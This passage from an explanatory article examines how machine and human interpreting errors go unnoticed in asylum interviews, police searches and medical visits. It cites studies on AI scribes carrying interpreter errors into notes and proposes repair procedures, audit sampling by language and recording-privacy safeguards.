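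In one chat, a parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies. The nanny understood from the Igbo translation that the child was stubborn and answered, "I can handle them," which the parent took as a yes. The nanny discovered the mistake only when the researchers showed him the transcript. The software dates from 2021, and current systems make fewer errors. But this error went unnoticed because the message seemed to make sense, and better systems still make errors of that kind.

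*Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (Čechovič, Komorníková et al., 2025) reports on misunderstandings in 14 two-person online meetings held through automatic speech translation. Each annotator found about nine per meeting, and the speakers showed no awareness of 43% of them. Translation errors caused 36.5% of the misunderstandings, and most of the rest came from delays, technical faults and the ordinary confusion that also occurs when people share a language.

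Software might warn speakers of misunderstandings, but too many false alarms would make the warnings hard to use. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, found 77% of the misunderstandings when it read the records afterwards, and 47% of its warnings were correct. At those rates, a half-hour meeting with nine misunderstandings would produce about 15 warnings, about seven of them correct.

### When the interpreter never sounds unsure

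Errors are hard to repair even with a good human interpreter. *Some Thoughts on Repair in Interpreter-mediated Asylum Interviews* (Wadensjö, 2025) analyses recordings of real interviews in Sweden. One applicant, given the name Ivan in the paper, said the authorities had accused him of stirring up hatred between Uighurs and Chinese people. The interpreter missed a word and asked him in Russian, "between the Uighurs and?" He supplied it, then added that he meant the Chinese in Xinjiang. The interpreter was still checking the earlier word, so the place name was left out of the Swedish minutes. Ivan later went through the minutes with his lawyer and did not notice it was missing.

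In a conversation in one language, the person who asked for the repair would normally confirm the answer, and the speaker would know it had been understood. Wadensjö points out that an interpreter often skips this confirmation and turns to the other person to finish the translation. The two people who need to understand each other may not know that a repair has taken place. In another interview, the interpreter explained the abbreviation ATO as "anti-terror operation", and the official typed "anti-terror organization".

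The interpreter's hesitation still helped recover the word she had missed. Another interpreter in the study stopped an applicant to say that long answers full of names and dates were hard to remember. But when an app turns a half-heard sentence into a fluent one, nobody has a reason to stop the conversation.

If a device gives no sign that its translation is uncertain, people may also blame each other for its errors. In Robertson and Díaz's study, a tenant politely asked in Igbo when someone could fix the ceiling. The English translation was "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling", and the person playing the landlord attributed the impatience to the tenant. A device should therefore alert both people, in their own languages, when it has missed something or had to guess. That would help with poor sound and unknown words, but not when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong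 translation.

### A procedure for repair

The steps below are a proposal. They give each task to whoever has the information to do it.

| Step | Who does it | With the bandage |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anyone, with one button, word or sign that silences the system | The nurse raises a hand when the man asks where to throw the bandage away |
| Return to the original | The system replays the message and shows its transcript, and the person who said it checks them | The English is correct, so the error came later |
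| Rephrase | The person whose message it was | "The bandage stays on until next Monday. Do not get it wet before Wednesday." |
| Confirm by another route | The listener shows what they understood, and the speaker judges it | The man points on a calendar to the day he will take it off |
| Tell both parties | The system announces the correction in both languages, and the conversation partner makes sure it has | "The first message was wrong. Do not remove the bandage on Wednesday." |
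| Correct the record | The conversation partner corrects notes and printed sheets, and the system keeps both versions with their times | The nurse corrects the man's instruction sheet and notes the error in his chart |

The announcement is still needed after the man has pointed to the right day, because he has now heard two instructions and may remember the first one at home. If the calendar shows that he still misunderstands, the nurse should call a qualified interpreter.

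The nurse is responsible for catching and correcting most errors because she controls the record and can call for help. Swedish officials urge asylum applicants to speak up at once if there is a communication problem, but Ivan couldn't have known from the Swedish that a place name was missing.

For an AAC user, the communication partner's main job is to wait while the user selects "That was wrong" and restates the message. Nobody else rephrases it. A Deaf signer needs a confirmation that doesn't depend on the same camera, such as a written date.

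### How an interpreting error gets into the notes

An uncorrected misunderstanding may end up in a medical record. The study by Rabotin and colleagues, published in July 2026, shows which planted errors reached the notes written by AI note-takers (scribes).

Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted out five scripted visits as patient, clinician and interpreter. The researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes in August 2025. Two investigators then checked each note for the interpreter's errors and agreed on 39 of 40 judgements.

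| Planted errors | Number | In the first scribe's notes | In the second scribe's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Substitutions | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Additions | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |
| Of these, in the patient's words | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Of these, in the clinician's words | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The difference between speakers is much larger than the difference between scribes. One plausible reason is that the clinician spoke English, so a scribe could take instructions directly from the original speech, but it had to understand Spanish to do the same with the patient's words. The first scribe sometimes managed this. When the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, the first scribe's note still mentioned it, while the second scribe's note did not.

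One omission shows how hard an error can be to trace. The clinician asked in English about bright red blood or black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient had neither. An auditor who compared the note with the clinician's question would find a match. The next doctor would read that the patient had no black stools, although the patient was never asked about them. Only the Spanish part of the recording could reveal the omission, and a clinic that deletes its audio once the note is ready would no longer have it.

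Rabotin and colleagues counted this case as a carried-over error, although one could argue that the scribes invented the denial. Leaving out such cases lowers the totals to 9 and 11 of 20. The sample was small and scripted, and the rates may differ for an AI interpreter because the interpreter in the study was human. Real visits may also be harder for scribes. *Beyond Time Saved* notes that researchers have only partly examined how scribes perform in interpreted visits, and *Ambient scribe in general practice* found poorer summaries when patients switched languages.

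How to handle an error found later seems to depend on whose words the interpreter changed. If it changed the patient's words, the chart is probably wrong. If it changed the clinician's words, as with the Tylenol dose, the chart is probably right, but someone has to phone the patient to correct the instruction.

### Failures in asylum, court and police work

The best-documented real failures came to light because someone went back to the original, usually after the harm.

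In 2020, a US court denied asylum to a Pashto-speaking woman because her written application didn't match her interviews. She had said she went through an event alone, but the application seemed to put other people there. A human translator compared the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we", according to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). Futurism, citing the Guardian, describes another woman, who was fleeing her abusive father and called him "mi jefe", colloquial Spanish for "my dad". A translation app translated it as her boss, and she too was refused asylum.

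Courts have examined police searches in more detail. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post written for interpreters, recounts two such cases. In one, a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate in 2017 to ask a driver, "Can I search the car?" The app translated "search" as "buscar", which means to look for something. The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of drugs. Professional interpreters later reviewed the exchange, and translating the Spanish back gave "Can I find the car?" A federal court ruled that the driver had not clearly consented and excluded the evidence.

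In Pennsylvania in 2018, another trooper passed a phone back and forth with a Spanish-speaking driver. Some long answers produced no translation, and one produced nonsense about a bear and a suitcase. The trooper did not use the professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle. The courts excluded the evidence here too, and the appeal ended three years after the stop.

The same post describes the arrest of a Palestinian construction worker in 2017. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic greeting meaning "good morning", which Facebook translated into Hebrew as "attack them". According to reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest. Police questioned him for several hours and released him once they learned of the mistake.

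Even the use of AI can go unnoticed. In October 2026, a British asylum judge noticed that a witness's letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format". The witness said he had written it in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the two. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, quotes the judge's regret that the tribunal, rather than the solicitors who filed the letter, had to spot this. Nobody identified a mistranslation, and the other side did not argue that the translation weakened the evidence.

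These cases don't show how often such failures happen. In Taipei Times (2023), a translator with the charity Respond Crisis Translation estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. In Rest of World, a member of the charity's Afghan team predicts that 40% of decisions would be wrong if asylum systems relied on machine translation. Neither figure comes from a count of cases, and the charity sees cases that have already gone wrong.

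Courts also reopen their records more readily than clinics do. A defence lawyer has a reason to question a translation, and a judge can order someone to check it. A patient with a badly translated discharge sheet may get worse without anyone checking the translation. Some people never learn that a translation exists. For example, ProPublica reported that a US immigration manual told officers to use free online translators on refugees' social media posts. A refugee could hardly dispute a translation that only the officer had seen.

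### Why complaint counts are too low

Suppose an AI interpreter makes 40 harmful errors in a month. If people notice a tenth of them and report half of those they notice, the hospital receives two complaints. In general,

complaints = E × d × r,

where E is the number of errors, d the share that someone notices and r the share of those that someone reports.

Now suppose an update makes the output more fluent but less accurate. Errors rise to 60, people notice one in 30, and they still report half of those, so the hospital receives one complaint. Errors have risen by half while complaints have halved, so a manager who watched only complaints would think the update had made the output more accurate.

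Complaints are still useful because they may reveal harm that an auditor wouldn't recognise. The hospital can raise r by making it easy to complain. People who can't read need a phone number where they can leave a spoken message in their own language. Deaf signers need to be able to send a signed video, and AAC users need a single selection that flags the last message and lets them explain later. A bilingual or signing staff member should handle the complaint, since the AI interpreter could mistranslate a complaint about itself. Relatives and clinicians should be able to report errors too.

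None of this raises d. To find errors that nobody noticed, the hospital has to look for them.

### Audits after release

An auditor needs the original speech or signing, the system's transcript, its output and any note written from it. Bilingual reviewers should listen to the original before they see the transcript, because the transcript may lead them to miss its mistakes. Deaf reviewers should likewise watch signed conversations before reading the transcript.

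Some vendors already review their systems' output. Haynes describes Lexi, a Boston start-up that keeps session logs and has clinicians and certified interpreters audit them regularly. Translators who use Jaide Health's system sort their corrections into style, clarity and critical errors of meaning. The companies set up these checks themselves, so a hospital should still choose its own sample of output and its own reviewers.

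A random sample will include very few conversations in rarer languages, where errors are often most common. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 interpreted conversations a month, about 100 of them in Somali, and can audit 200. A random sample would include only about two in Somali, but the hospital can deliberately audit more of them.

| Language | Conversations | Random sample | Adjusted sample | With a critical error in the adjusted sample |
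|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 9,000 | 180 | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| Vietnamese | 900 | 18 | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| Somali | 100 | 2 | 50 | 15 (30%) |

These numbers are invented. The adjusted sample contains 26 conversations with critical errors, or 13%, but that overstates the overall rate because Somali makes up a quarter of the sample and only 1% of the conversations. Weighting each language by its real share gives

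0.90 × 5% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 30% = 5.7%.

The hospital needs this figure to track the whole service over time, and it needs the 30% figure to decide that Somali speakers should go back to human interpreters. It can oversample conversations about medicines, consent and discharge in the same way. To do so, it must record the language and tool used in each conversation, as *Beyond translation* recommends for routine discharge instructions. That review also recommends that health systems monitor safety outcomes linked to language, such as harm after a misunderstood instruction.

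Reviewers should note whether anyone in the conversation noticed each error. If they find 30 errors and someone noticed three, the hospital can estimate d, the share of errors noticed, at 10%, which suggests that its complaint count leaves out most errors.

Software errors also tend to repeat. A human interpreter who mishears "dry" may never do it again, but an app that mistranslates "keep the bandage dry" will probably do so for the next patient. When an audit finds such an error, staff should search other conversations for the same phrase and contact anyone who may have received the wrong instruction.

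Rabotin and colleagues warn that AI models change often and without announcement, so testing only after announced updates isn't enough. A hospital can run the same recorded test messages several times each week to learn how much the output normally varies. If a dose changes, a "not" is added or dropped, or the variation suddenly grows, staff can stop using the system for risky topics and audit more conversations until they know why.

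### Recording and privacy

Audits need recordings, and recording can change what people say. The clinician who writes online as drgigimagan describes patients who stopped talking the way they used to once an AI scribe was in use. That is one person's account, but the concern is reasonable for a patient talking about abuse or immigration status. An audit may then find that the translation was accurate even though the patient left out the most important thing.

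Removing names doesn't make a recording anonymous, because a voice can identify its speaker. Čechovič and colleagues silenced personal details in their recordings and still needed consent to release the rest. For interviews with refugees, they recorded officials acting out both roles, because asking real refugees for consent was usually not feasible.

People who refuse recording may also have the most to lose from an error. If a hospital audits only patients who agree to be recorded, it could miss problems in the other patients' conversations. It can instead ask those who refuse whether an interpreter may listen live and write down only the type of each error. Refusing both should not affect a patient's care.

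Haynes notes that the free Google Translate app and Apple's translation features do not comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and that Apple's may send data to the company's servers. A clinician who uses them on a personal phone may expose a private conversation and leave the hospital with no record to audit.

The hospital could choose its 200 conversations in advance and record only those, to avoid storing the other 98%. But then it couldn't investigate a complaint about an unrecorded conversation or search for a repeated error. A reasonable compromise is to ask for consent to keep all recordings for 30 days, encrypted and closed to ordinary staff, and then delete everything except audited extracts and recordings needed for open complaints. Thirty days is too short for asylum or criminal cases, where an error may surface years later, so the original recording should stay with the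 case file for as long as anyone can appeal.

Recording puts more of AAC users' privacy at risk. A hospital recording covers one appointment, but a speech device's log can hold most of what its owner says to anyone, including jokes, arguments and remarks about their caregivers. Weinberg changed what he said because his own research app was recording him, even though he had more control over that log than most users will have.

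For these users, the log should stay on the device and be off by default. Relatives and care staff should have no access unless the user grants it, since the user's complaints may be about them. A clinic that wants to check the device's predictions can ask the user to choose some messages from appointments, or record a few agreed sessions, and let the user see each extract before a reviewer does. The reviewer then gets a smaller and less random sample, and users may leave out the conversations that went worst. Users can still report how many messages came out wrong that week without showing anyone the words.
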